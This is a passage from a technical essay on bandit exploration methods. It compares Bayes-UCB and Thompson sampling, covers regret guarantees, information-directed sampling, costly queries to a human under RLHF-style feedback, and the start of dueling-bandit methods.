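Many algorithms use this idea, and they differ in how they calculate the bound. Kaufmann, Cappe and Garivier (2012), in *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems*, take it from the posterior. Their algorithm, Bayes-UCB, gives each action an index equal to a quantile of the posterior for its mean reward. If π is that posterior for action a after the evidence so far, and Q(p; π) is the value that the mean reward falls below with probability p, then the index in round t is

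$$q_a(t) = Q\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{t(\log t)^c};\; \pi\right)$$

The constant c matters mainly for proofs. With c = 0, the level is 1 − 1/t, so the agent uses the median in round 2, the 90% quantile in round 10 and the 99% quantile in round 100.

The level has to rise because a fixed one can make the agent abandon a good action permanently. Suppose an agent always used the 95% quantile to choose between the known 0.6 machine and an unknown machine with a uniform prior. After three failures in a row, the unknown machine's index would be 0.527. The agent would return to the known machine, learn nothing more about the other one, and so never try it again. A machine that pays 70% of the time fails on its first three plays with probability 2.7%, and the agent then loses an average of 0.1 per round forever. With a rising level, the index of a neglected action increases until the agent tries it again.

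The choice of 1/t limits how often the bound on the best action is too low. If this happens with probability of about 1/t in round t, the expected number of such errors over T rounds is about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T. That sum grows like log T, the same rate as the regret that no good algorithm can avoid.

The extra factor (log t)^c makes the agent much more optimistic. In an earlier workshop paper, *On the efficiency of Bayesian bandit algorithms*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier needed c to be at least 5 for their proof, and used the logarithm of the total number of rounds in place of log t. If the unknown machine never pays, an agent using the formula above would have tried it five times by round 100 with c = 0, and thirteen times with c = 5. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022), which generalises the algorithm to approximate posteriors, reports that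 c = 0 performs very well in practice.

### The Gaussian and linear forms

If the posterior for an action's mean reward is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, its quantiles have a simple form:

$$q_a(t) = m + z_t\, s$$

Here z_t is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution. At level 1 − 1/t, it is 1.28 in round 10, 2.33 in round 100, 3.09 in round 1,000 and 4.75 in round 1,000,000. The weight on uncertainty therefore grows very slowly, while s shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials.

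Suppose an agent believes action A's value has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1, and action B's has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. In round 100, their upper confidence bounds are 1.23 and 1.20, so the agent takes A. In round 1,000, with the same beliefs, the bounds would be 1.31 and 1.43, so it would take B. A Thompson agent with these beliefs would take B with probability 5.7% in every round.

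The index comes from a prior, so the agent can compute it for an action it has never tried. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) contrasts this with non-Bayesian versions, which have to try every action once to get started. That is impossible when there are more actions than rounds, which is always the case when the actions are pieces of text.

With that many actions, the agent has to learn about actions it has never tried from those it has. The simplest way is a linear model. Each action a has a list of d known numbers, its feature vector φ(a), and its expected reward is φ(a)ᵀθ for an unknown vector of weights θ. If the prior over θ is normal with normal noise in the rewards, the posterior is also normal, with a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, set out both rules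 for this model. The upper confidence agent takes the action that maximises

$$\phi(a)^\top \mu + \beta \log(t)\,\sqrt{\phi(a)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(a)}$$

where β is a constant that the designer chooses. The square root is the posterior standard deviation of that action's expected reward. The Thompson agent draws a vector θ̂ from the posterior and takes the action with the highest φ(a)ᵀθ̂.

A small example with two features shows how trying one action can change the agent's beliefs about others. The two weights have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The three actions have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The agent tries action (1, 0) and gets a reward of 1. The table gives its updated beliefs about each action's expected reward, along with an index equal to the mean plus two standard deviations.

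| Features of the action | Trials | Mean | Standard deviation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.91 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 2.05 |

The agent next takes the action with features (0.8, 0.6), which it has never tried. That action shares most of its features with one that did well, and the agent still has something to learn about it.

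The features can come from a neural network instead of being written by hand. The agent uses the activations of the network's last hidden layer as φ and keeps a posterior only over the weights that turn those activations into a reward. This posterior doesn't account for uncertainty about the features, so the agent's uncertainty will be too small wherever the features are poor.

### Both rules on the same problem

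Now give both agents the earlier choice between the known 0.6 machine and the untried one. (One trial of the untried machine adds 0.033 to the value of each later decision, though neither agent calculates this.)

A Thompson agent tries the unknown machine whenever it draws a payout rate above 0.6, which happens 40% of the time. The quantile agent, using level 1 − 1/t, gives it an index of 0 in round 1, 0.5 in round 2 and 0.667 in round 3, so it first tries the machine in round 3. If every trial fails, the two agents behave as follows:

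| Failures so far | Posterior | Thompson agent's chance of trying the machine | Round in which the quantile agent tries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 40% | 3 |
| 1 | Beta(1, 2) | 16% | 7 |
| 2 | Beta(1, 3) | 6.4% | 16 |
| 3 | Beta(1, 4) | 2.6% | 40 |
| 4 | Beta(1, 5) | 1.0% | 98 |

After the second failure, in round 7, the quantile agent goes back to the known machine. The unknown machine's index has reached only 0.536 by round 10 and passes 0.6 in round 16.

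The last two columns are closely related because the quantile at level 1 − 1/t lies above 0.6 exactly when the posterior probability that θ exceeds 0.6 is greater than 1/t. A Thompson agent tries the machine with that same probability. So with one unknown action and one known one, the quantile agent tries the unknown action exactly when a Thompson agent with the same beliefs would try it with probability above 1/t. After two failures this probability is 0.064, which first exceeds 1/t in round 16.

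A success makes both agents more inclined to play the machine again. If the trial in round 3 succeeds, the machine's index in round 4 is 0.866, so the quantile agent plays it again. A Thompson agent with the same record would play it 64% of the time.

The rules also give similar results on the three-action problem. After 2,005 plays, the quantile agent's indices for the three actions are about 0.65, 0.45 and 0.92, so it tries action 3 at once. If action 3 failed every time from then on, the agent would drop it after seven more trials. By then, a Thompson agent would be trying it in only about 0.1% of rounds.

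The two methods also perform similarly in experiments. In *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, Kaufmann (2016) found that Bayes-UCB sometimes did slightly better than Thompson sampling and sometimes slightly worse. She did find a difference when she averaged regret over problems drawn from a uniform prior, with between five and twenty actions and up to 20,000 rounds. Thompson sampling's average regret grew at close to the theoretical minimum rate, while that of Bayes-UCB grew faster.

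### What the regret guarantees promise

A frequentist guarantee holds for every fixed set of true payout rates, whatever the agent believed at the start, while a Bayesian guarantee holds on average over problems drawn from the agent's prior. The Bayesian guarantee therefore depends on the prior being right, and it may not hold for a particular problem.

The benchmark for frequentist guarantees is a result that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985. If an algorithm does well across all problems of a given type, then the number of times it plays an inferior action a must eventually grow at least as fast as

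$$\frac{\log T}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a, \mu^*)}$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the payouts of that action and those of the best one. It measures how easily the data tell the two apart. If the best machine pays 0.6, the divergence is 0.184 for a machine that pays 0.3 and 0.020 for one that pays 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds the formula gives about 50 plays of the 0.3 machine and 450 of the 0.5 machine, for a total regret of about 15 and 45. A close runner-up costs less per play but takes much longer to rule out. For a machine that never pays, the divergence is 0.916 and the formula gives ten plays, which is exactly how often the quantile agent in the table would have tried it by round 10,000.

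Both rules reach this benchmark, under different assumptions. Kaufmann proved it for a slightly modified Bayes-UCB with c of at least 7. Her proof covers payouts from any one-parameter exponential family, which includes yes-or-no payouts and normal ones with known variance. The priors must be independent and give positive density to every possible mean, but can otherwise be almost anything. The proof also requires known limits that keep the true means away from the extremes. The proofs for Thompson sampling hold only for particular priors. Kaufmann cites one case, normal payouts with unknown mean and variance, where the prior determines whether Thompson sampling is optimal.

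The Bayesian guarantees cover many more problems, including those where actions share information. Russo and Van Roy proved that with K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret of Thompson sampling is at most

$$2\min\{K, T\} + 4\sqrt{KT(2 + 6\log T)}$$

for any prior, including one in which the actions are correlated, provided it is the prior from which the problem really comes. The square root is the important part, because it means that regret per round falls towards zero. The constants are too loose to predict performance. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds the bound is about 9,600, when the worst conceivable regret is 10,000. After a million rounds it comes to 0.12 per round.

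A bound that grows with K is useless when there are millions of actions. For linear models, Russo and Van Roy obtained one that grows like d√T log T, where d is the number of features, and the number of actions does not appear in it. A later paper sharpened this for finite sets of actions. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, showed that the expected regret in a linear problem is at most

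$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, H(A^*)\, d\, T}$$

where H(A*) is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which action is best, measured with natural logarithms. With a million equally plausible actions, ten features and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 831, or 0.08 per round. If the agent starts out 99% sure of the best action and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the others, the bound falls to about 99. Most earlier bounds took no account of what the agent already knew.

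### Why a proof for one rule often works for the other

Russo and Van Roy analysed Thompson sampling as if it used upper confidence bounds, although it does not. Let f(a) be the true expected reward of action a and U(a) an upper confidence bound on it, calculated from the evidence so far.

For an agent that follows the bounds, the regret in one round splits into two parts. The chosen action A has the highest bound, so U(A*) is no larger than U(A), and therefore

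$$f(A^*) - f(A) \;\le\; \big[U(A) - f(A)\big] + \big[f(A^*) - U(A^*)\big]$$

The left bracket is the amount by which the bound exceeds the reward of the action taken, and it shrinks as the agent gathers evidence about that action. The other bracket is positive only if the bound on the best action was too low, which is rare when the bounds are good. Proofs for upper confidence methods mostly consist of bounding these two brackets.

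A Thompson agent does not maximise U, so the inequality need not hold in a given round. But probability matching provides a substitute. Given the evidence so far, A and A* have the same distribution and U is a fixed function, so U(A) and U(A*) have the same average. Adding one and subtracting the other changes nothing on average, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(A^*) - f(A)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[U(A) - f(A)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[f(A^*) - U(A^*)\big]$$

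This is true for any U. In the example with the untried machine, the Thompson agent's expected regret in the first round is 0.12, because an agent with perfect knowledge would earn 0.68 and the Thompson agent earns 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56. If the bound is 0.9 for the unknown machine and 0.6 for the known one, the two parts are 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16 and 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.04, which add up to 0.12. The 0.8 is the unknown machine's average payout in the cases where it is the better one. If the unknown machine's bound is 0.7 instead, the parts are 0.08 and 0.04, and the total is still 0.12.

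An upper confidence agent's regret depends on the particular bounds it uses. A Thompson sampling agent uses none, so an analyst can choose whichever bounds are most convenient for the proof. Existing proofs for upper confidence methods therefore also give guarantees for Thompson sampling, but these guarantees are only Bayesian and require the agent to sample from the correct posterior. Some proofs also rely more heavily on the agent choosing the action with the highest bound. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023), which analyses Bayes-UCB, says that extending its results to Thompson sampling would not be trivial for this reason.

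An upper confidence agent can perform poorly when its bounds don't suit the problem. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that shows each visitor 100 items out of 1,000, with the goal of getting a click on one. The upper confidence agent used a standard formula to compute a separate bound for each item, then chose the list that looked best if every item were as attractive as its bound. All 100 items are very unlikely to be that attractive at once, so the agent greatly overestimated the value of whole lists. Its total regret over 20,000 rounds was 1,223, against 72 for Thompson sampling. Shrinking the uncertainty bonus to a twentieth of its standard size, roughly the best setting they found, reduced its regret to 115. In a smaller version with 50 items and lists of ten, a tuned upper confidence agent did better than Thompson sampling, with a regret of 160 against 183, although it had the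 advantage of being tuned on simulations of the same problem.

The two methods also differ in computation. For a linear reward and a set of actions defined by linear constraints, a Thompson agent solves a linear program, which is routine. Russo and Van Roy point out that maximising the upper confidence bound over the same set is NP-hard. In favour of upper confidence bounds, Kaufmann notes that where sampling is the only option, an agent can estimate a quantile from several samples, which may be more robust than relying on one. This works best in early rounds, because by round 10,000 only one draw in 10,000 lies above the quantile the agent needs, and the agent must estimate such a quantile for every action it considers.

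### Short horizons

Neither rule accounts for how many rounds are left. In the earlier example with four plays, both earn less on average than an agent that ignores the unknown machine. Thompson sampling earns 2.325 and the quantile agent earns 2.333, against 2.4 for ignoring the machine and 2.433 for the exact plan. If a Thompson agent has not yet tried the unknown machine by the last play, it still tries it 40% of the time, though the result can't improve any later decision. The quantile agent waits until round 3 to experiment, which leaves only one play to use what it learned.

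The problem is worse when there are many actions. Russo and colleagues imagine a gambler who plays slot machines until some friends arrive. If the gambler expects fewer plays than there are machines, it is better to settle for the best of the first few than to keep looking. An agent using Thompson sampling keeps looking, because some untried machine is probably the best. They mention a variant, satisficing Thompson sampling, that looks for an action close enough to the best. An agent that learns from human feedback faces the same problem, because it will get judgments on only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, unless what it learns about one response carries over to others.

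If the agent knows how many rounds remain, it can use a finite-horizon version of the Gittins index, which falls as the end approaches. In their workshop paper, Kaufmann and colleagues simulated two-machine problems over 500 rounds and found clearly less regret with this index than with Bayes-UCB. They called the resulting policy optimal, but Kaufmann later explained that it is only a good approximation, since the optimality result requires discounting. The index takes far more computing, and her later experiments used it only up to 1,000 rounds.

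### Wrong priors

A prior that is too vague wastes trials. Russo and colleagues give the example of choosing among advertisements when past experience suggests that about 1% of people click. An agent with a uniform prior starts out expecting a 50% click rate, and an advertisement has to go unclicked 48 times in a row before the agent's estimate falls to 2%. In their simulations with three advertisements, the uniform prior slowed learning and increased regret. The increase can be modest, though. In the problem with 1,000 items, replacing a well-chosen prior with a uniform one raised Thompson sampling's regret by only 15%.

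A prior that is confident and wrong does much more damage. Suppose the unknown machine pays 90% of the time but the agent's prior is Beta(1, 20), the belief it would have after starting from a uniform prior and seeing nineteen failures. Under that prior, the probability that the machine pays more than 60% of the time is about one in 91 million. A Thompson agent would first try the machine after about 91 million rounds on average, and the quantile agent at level 1 − 1/t would take about as long. Kaufmann's theorem applies to this prior because the density is positive everywhere, so the agent's regret does eventually grow at the best possible rate, but the agent loses about 27 million successes before it first tries the machine.

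Russo and Van Roy show that an agent with a wrong prior has at most the regret it would have if that prior were correct, multiplied by the largest ratio of the true prior density to the assumed one. For the three advertisements, whose true priors were Beta(1, 50), Beta(1, 100) and Beta(1, 200), that ratio is a million, so the limit is of little use for predicting actual regret. For the overconfident prior, if the machine's payout rate came from a uniform distribution, the ratio is infinite and there is no finite limit.

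### Delayed and batched feedback

Both rules assume that the agent sees each outcome before it chooses again. Human feedback often arrives in batches instead, as in periodic RLHF.

The quantile rule works poorly with delayed feedback because it is deterministic. Until new evidence arrives, the posterior stays the same and the agent keeps making the same choice. Suppose an agent must choose 100 plays across ten untried machines with uniform priors before it sees any result. All ten indices are equal, so an agent that breaks ties in a fixed order will put all 100 plays on one machine and learn nothing about the other nine. A Thompson agent makes a fresh draw from the posterior for each play, so it plays each machine about ten times.

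Randomness helps less when the batch is large compared with what there is to learn. With the known 0.6 machine, one unknown machine and a batch of 100 starting in round 3, the quantile agent puts every play on the unknown machine, for an expected loss of 10. The Thompson agent puts about 40 there, for an expected loss of 4. Perfect information would add 0.080 to the expected reward of each later decision, and ten trials would have provided 0.070 of that, so most of the remaining thirty are wasted. The agent makes them because it draws without accounting for trials whose results are still pending.

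## Asking a person as a separate and costly action

Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds both restrict exploration to actions that might be the best. Russo and colleagues give an example in which this is a serious mistake. An agent has K ordinary actions, numbered 1 to K. One of them always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The agent can also take action 0, which gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good action.

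Action 0 never gives a reward above 1/2, so it is never the best choice, but its reward reveals θ. A reward of 0.05, for example, means that action 10 is the good one. An agent that takes action 0 first and then switches to the good action loses less than 1 in total reward, however large K is. A Thompson agent never takes action 0, because that action is not the best under any draw from its posterior. It tries the ordinary actions one at a time and loses (K − 1)/2 on average, which is about 500 with a thousand actions.

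An agent that follows upper confidence bounds fails for the same reason if each bound is the highest average reward the action could have. The bound is 1 for every untried ordinary action and at most 1/2 for action 0. Bayes-UCB, which uses a quantile as its bound, happens to avoid this failure. With a thousand actions, each ordinary action has only a 0.1% chance of giving a reward, so its quantile is zero for the first thousand rounds, while action 0 always gives some reward. But Bayes-UCB would never choose the informative action if it were a question known to give less reward than any other action.

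### When only a person knows what an outcome is worth

In the bandit problems so far, the agent saw the reward after each action. An AI system that acts for a person often sees what happened but not how much the person values it. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) model this situation as a bandit problem in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*. In each round, the agent either takes one of N actions in its environment or asks a person one of N questions, each corresponding to one action.

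- Action a produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability φ, and otherwise outcome 0.
- The person values outcome 1 of that action at θ and outcome 0 at 1 − θ, where θ is also unknown.
- The question about action a gets the answer "yes" with probability θ. It earns −1 and uses up the round.

Each action has its own φ and θ, all with independent uniform priors. The agent sees outcomes and answers but never sees a reward. The expected reward of an action is

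$$\varphi\theta + (1-\varphi)(1-\theta)$$

An action's value is high when the action tends to produce the outcome the person prefers. An action with φ = 0.9 has a value of 0.82 if θ is 0.9 and 0.18 if θ is 0.1.

Until the agent asks about an action, its estimate of θ stays at 1/2, so the action's expected reward is φ/2 + (1 − φ)/2 = 1/2, whatever φ is. Observing outcomes alone therefore never gives the agent a reason to prefer one action to another. With 16 actions, the best one gives a reward of about 0.80 on average, so an agent that never asks gets about 0.30 less than that per round for as long as it runs.

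A Thompson agent never asks a question, because a question gives a reward of −1 and every action gives at least 0, so the probability that a question is the best choice is zero. An agent that uses upper confidence bounds never asks either, for the same reason. Jeon and Van Roy prove that the Thompson agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

One lemma used to prove that result is wrong as stated, although the result still holds. According to the lemma, the Thompson agent chooses uniformly among the N actions in every round. This is true at the start and stays true with only two actions, but with three or more it fails once the agent has learned about outcomes. Suppose the agent knows that action 1 produces outcome 1 half the time, while actions 2 and 3 always produce it. Action 1 is then worth exactly 1/2, and each of the others is equally likely to be worth anything from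 0 to 1. Action 1 is best only if both others are worth less than 1/2, so the Thompson agent picks it 25% of the time and each of the others 37.5% of the time. But all three actions still have an expected reward of 1/2, so favouring two of them does not increase the agent's expected reward.

### The information ratio

The agent needs a rule that gives credit for information even when the action that provides it is a poor one. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed one. Let π be a way of randomising over the available actions, Δ(π) its expected regret in the current round, and g(π) its expected information gain about which action is best. Information-directed sampling chooses the π that minimises the information ratio:

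$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

In a small example, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, depending on a person's preference. The agent starts with even odds on which is which and never observes these rewards. Asking the person gives a reward of −1 and reveals which action gives 1.

Guessing loses 0.5 on average and yields no information. Asking yields one bit but loses 2, because the agent earns −1 in a round where it could have earned 1. If the agent asks with probability q, its expected regret is 0.5 + 1.5q and its expected information gain is q bits.

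| Probability of asking | Expected regret | Information gain (bits) | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 4.23 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The ratio is lowest at q = 1/3, so the agent asks with probability 1/3 in each round until it has asked. On average it guesses twice before asking, losing 1 on the guesses and 2 on the question, so it loses about 3 over 100 rounds. Thompson sampling never asks and loses 50, while an agent that asks in the first round loses 2.

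Asking at once is best here because the agent has 100 rounds in which to use the answer. With fewer than four rounds, it would do better to guess. Information-directed sampling ignores how many rounds remain, and its delay in asking limits the loss if there are only a few. Over a long run, the delay less than doubles the average loss. If asking loses D in the round and guessing loses d, with D at least twice d, the agent asks with probability d/(D − d) each round and loses 2(D − d) in total on average, compared with D for asking at once.

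It also matters that the agent chooses randomly between asking and guessing, because guessing leaves its beliefs unchanged. If those beliefs always determined a single choice, the agent would either ask immediately or guess forever. Russo and Van Roy use a similar example to show that any such deterministic rule has regret that grows in proportion to time under some prior. They also prove that information-directed sampling never needs to randomize among more than two actions, which keeps the calculation manageable.

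The square in the ratio makes a guarantee possible. By definition, the expected regret in a round is the square root of the ratio times the information gain. The total information gain cannot exceed the entropy H(A*) of the agent's initial beliefs about which action is best. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, it follows that the expected regret over T rounds is at most

$$\sqrt{\Gamma \, H(A^*)\, T}$$

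In the example, this bound is √(3 × 1 × 100) ≈ 17, while the actual loss is 3. The entropy bound for Thompson sampling in linear problems has the same form, with Γ = d/2. Information-directed sampling minimises the ratio, so any upper limit on Thompson sampling's ratio that holds for all beliefs also applies to information-directed sampling.

Russo and Van Roy also describe a problem where one of 1,024 items is valuable and the agent can test any mixture of items at once. Information-directed sampling performs a binary search, testing half of the remaining candidates each round, and finds the valuable item in ten rounds. Thompson sampling tests one item at a time because only a single item could be the best choice, so it may need about a thousand rounds.

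### Which information counts

Russo and Van Roy count only information about which action is best, and illustrate why with a shop that can display any set of products. The customer always picks their favourite from the display, so showing everything is optimal and the shop doesn't need to learn their preferences. But an agent that valued information about all of the customer's preferences would keep removing favourites to find out their second choice, third choice and so on.

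Jeon and Van Roy use the broader measure anyway, counting information about every φ and θ. Because all questions in their problem cost the same, this measure leads the agent to ask whichever one would teach it most about any preference, even if it already knows that the action concerned is poor.

They still prove that the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If A is the number of actions and questions together, the expected regret is at most

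$$\sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\; A^{3/4}\, T^{3/4}$$

The bound's constants are very loose. With 16 actions and 16 questions, the bound does not drop below the loss of an agent that never asks until about four trillion rounds have passed.

Jeon and Van Roy's proof can give a better rate. It compares information-directed sampling with a simpler agent, which draws an action by Thompson sampling and then, with a small probability ε, asks about that action instead of taking it. With A actions and T rounds, they set ε to (A/T)^(1/2) when T is larger than A. Setting ε to (A/T)^(1/3) in the same inequality gives a bound proportional to A^(5/6) T^(2/3), up to the same logarithmic factor, once T is at least 8A. This bound also applies to the simpler agent, so a Thompson agent that knows T can avoid linear regret by asking at random, in about one round in 40 if there are 16 actions and a million rounds.

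Jeon and Van Roy simulated the problem with 16 actions, averaging over ten random instances. The regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly like √T, which is better than either bound. They compared it with two agents that explored for 3,200 or 16,000 rounds, trying each action and each question equally often, and then always took the action that looked best. The expected loss from this exploration was about 3,400 in the shorter case and 16,900 in the longer one. Even after trying each action and question 100 or 500 times, these agents often failed to identify the best action, and their regret kept growing in proportion to time. The simulation did not include an agent that chose its questions carefully and then stopped asking, which would have been a harder test.

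### Asking first and then stopping

Jeon and Van Roy also prove that exploring first and exploiting afterwards has regret of at least order A + T. However long the exploration lasts, there is some chance that the wrong action looks best when it ends, and the agent then loses the difference in reward between that action and the best one in every later round. They see current training of language models on human feedback as following this pattern. Repeating the pattern on a fixed schedule does not help. If an agent has at least a 10% chance of asking in every block of 100 rounds, for example, its questions add at least 0.001 per round to its regret on average, forever, so questions have to become rarer over time.

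The result assumes that the length of exploration stays fixed as T grows. Other work shows that asking first can work very well when the agent knows T and can adapt its questions to T.

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented at a workshop in 2016), Krueger, Evans and colleagues studied a bandit in which the agent must give up an amount c of reward to see the reward of the action it has just taken. They noted that neither optimism nor Thompson sampling can determine when the agent should look, since looking is always worse by c than taking the same action without looking. They also ruled out valuing only the next observation, because this again makes the agent stop looking too early, and any method that scores each action separately, as the Gittins index does.

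Paying to look makes near-ties expensive. To tell apart two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, an agent needs something like 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse action loses only Δ, for a total of about 1/Δ. At a price of c per observation, the total is about c/Δ². Settling on the wrong action without looking loses TΔ. The hardest gap is the one where looking and not looking cost the same:

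| Over a million rounds | Hardest gap | Approximate loss | General rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations are free | 0.001 | 1,000 | √T |
| Each observation costs 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | c^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, proved that no algorithm can beat the second rate in the worst case. The √T growth in Jeon and Van Roy's simulation is consistent with this because the worst case is a near-tie chosen to be as hard as possible for the given T, and such ties are uncommon when the problem is drawn from a uniform prior.

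Tucker and colleagues also found that an agent can reach the optimal rate by requesting a fixed number of observations and then asking for no more. Suppose that an ordinary bandit algorithm's regret after n observed rounds is at most K√n. Requesting n observations then loses at most about cn + TK/√n in total, which is smallest when n = (TK/2c)^(2/3). If the cost of a question rises eightfold, the agent should ask a quarter as many, and this bound on its loss doubles. Thompson sampling can still choose the actions, as long as a separate rule decides how many observations to request.

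Paying for a fixed number of observations wastes money on easy problems. Krueger and colleagues suggested estimating how many observations in a row it would take to bring the second-best action level with the leader. Their agent pays while the cost of those observations is below a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now. Under Tucker and colleagues' adaptive rule, the agent pays whenever one more observation would lower an upper bound on future regret by more than its price. In Tucker and colleagues' tests, Krueger and colleagues' rule stopped paying sooner and settled on the wrong action more often. These mistakes did little harm in short runs or when the actions were nearly equal, but considerable harm otherwise. On data from Yahoo's front page, the adaptive rule did as well as a linear model fitted in advance to all the data at no charge.

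Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) proved in *The Price of Knowledge* that, in problems of this kind, an agent can do all its asking first without lowering its expected reward. An agent that asks in only some rounds can be replaced by one that carries out those rounds first, in their original order, then picks at random one of the actions the original agent would have taken in the other rounds and repeats it to the end. The agent learns only when it asks, so moving the other rounds doesn't change its evidence, and the randomly chosen action has the same expected reward as the original mixture. The agent can still decide when to stop asking as the answers come in.

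This result covers the two-action example, where asking at once beat information-directed sampling by 2 to 3, but not Jeon and Van Roy's problem, in which taking an action reveals its outcome for free. There, an agent can ask fewer questions by acting first. If it learns that an action produces each outcome half the time, that action is worth 1/2 whatever the person prefers, so asking about it is pointless. The proof also assumes that T is known. When it isn't, the agent can assume a value and double it each time it runs out, which worked well in Tucker and colleagues' experiments.

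Questions can also differ in how much effort they take to answer. Schur and colleagues point out that judging a short factual answer takes little effort, while judging a long mathematical derivation may take an expert a lot of time. Their algorithm learns about actions that are hard to judge from similar ones that are easier to judge. In simulations where the hard actions had such neighbours, the algorithm's total loss barely changed as the maximum effort per question rose, while the losses of methods that ignored differences in effort increased.

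### Questions in longer tasks

In a task with many steps, some situations are unavoidable. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game. Asking how good that position is cannot change any decision, so the agent should ask only where its choices make a difference. It can learn how its actions change the situation without asking, and use that knowledge to decide where to ask.

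Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, show how optimism fails in such tasks. An agent in a corridor can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin further away, but it sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which gives a negative reward. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it at least once to learn this. An optimistic agent believes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. It sees no reward, so its belief never changes and it keeps taking the same coin forever. Thompson sampling has the same weakness if pressing the button is a poor choice under every hypothesis the agent considers.

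Parisi and colleagues' alternative explores without relying on optimism. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each situation. When the least-tried combination falls too far behind, the agent goes there and tries it, whatever reward it expects. Otherwise it does what currently looks best. They prove that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy, provided that every reward is visible under some conditions. In small simulated worlds, it learned faster than existing methods. Visiting every combination is impossible when the actions are pieces of text. The assumption about visible rewards can also fail. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of task, considers rewards that the agent can never observe. It also gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves, after which the agent sees no rewards although the task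 is still the same.

An agent could instead plan over its beliefs, treating questions as possible actions. Schulze and Evans (2018) took this approach in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, but Tucker and colleagues report that the computation limited their bandit tests to 40 rounds.

Using information gain is less demanding. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) extends the idea to tasks with many steps, with an average regret that grows like √T over T episodes. Its algorithms add a weighted information gain term to the expected reward instead of dividing one by the other. The choice of weight then matters a great deal. In the two-action example, an agent that added information gain to expected reward one round at a time would ask immediately if it valued a bit of information at more than 1.5 units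 of reward, and never if it valued a bit at less.

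## Choosing which two outputs a person compares

An agent that asks a person for a comparison must choose two outputs to show, but Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds each pick a single action. Sixteen candidate responses to a prompt make 120 possible pairs, and the most useful pair may not include the response that currently looks best.

### The dueling bandit

Theorists study this choice as the dueling bandit, a problem in which the agent picks two options in each round and learns only which one a person prefers. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the person by a table that gives, for every pair, the probability of preferring the first option to the second. The table can contain cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and then it is unclear which option is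 best. The Bradley–Terry model rules out cycles because it gives every option a single reward.

Regret has to take both options into account. The most common definition averages their rewards. If y* is the best option and the agent shows y and y′, the regret in that round is

$$r(y^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(y) + r(y')\big]$$

If the best response has a reward of 1 and the agent shows two with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, its regret is 0.3. Weak regret counts only the better of the two and would be 0.1 here. It suits a chatbot that offers two drafts and lets the user keep one. (Busa-Fekete and colleagues measure the gaps in win probability instead of reward.)

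Average regret reaches zero only when both options are as good as the best one. If there is a single best option, the agent has to compare it with itself, and the person's answer gives no information. An agent that minimises average regret therefore asks fewer and fewer useful questions as it succeeds, which is sensible if people have to live with whatever it shows them. But nobody uses the responses that paid labellers read, and comparing two bad responses costs as much as comparing two good ones. Only the final policy's quality matters, so average regret is the wrong target for most RLHF data collection, although several of the selection rules below come from work on minimising it.

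### Double Thompson sampling

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, keep a separate posterior for each pair of options. If i has beaten j in B_ij comparisons and lost B_ji, the posterior for the probability that i beats j is Beta(B_ij + 1, B_ji + 1). In each round, the agent does the following:

1. Using upper confidence bounds, drop the options that are unlikely to beat as many others as the best option does.
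2. Draw a win probability for every pair from its posterior. The first pick is the remaining option that beats the most others in this draw.
3. Draw again, independently, for each option's chance of beating the first pick. The first pick's chance against itself counts as exactly 1/2.
4. Leave out any option that is already almost certain to beat the first pick. Of the rest, take the one with the highest draw.

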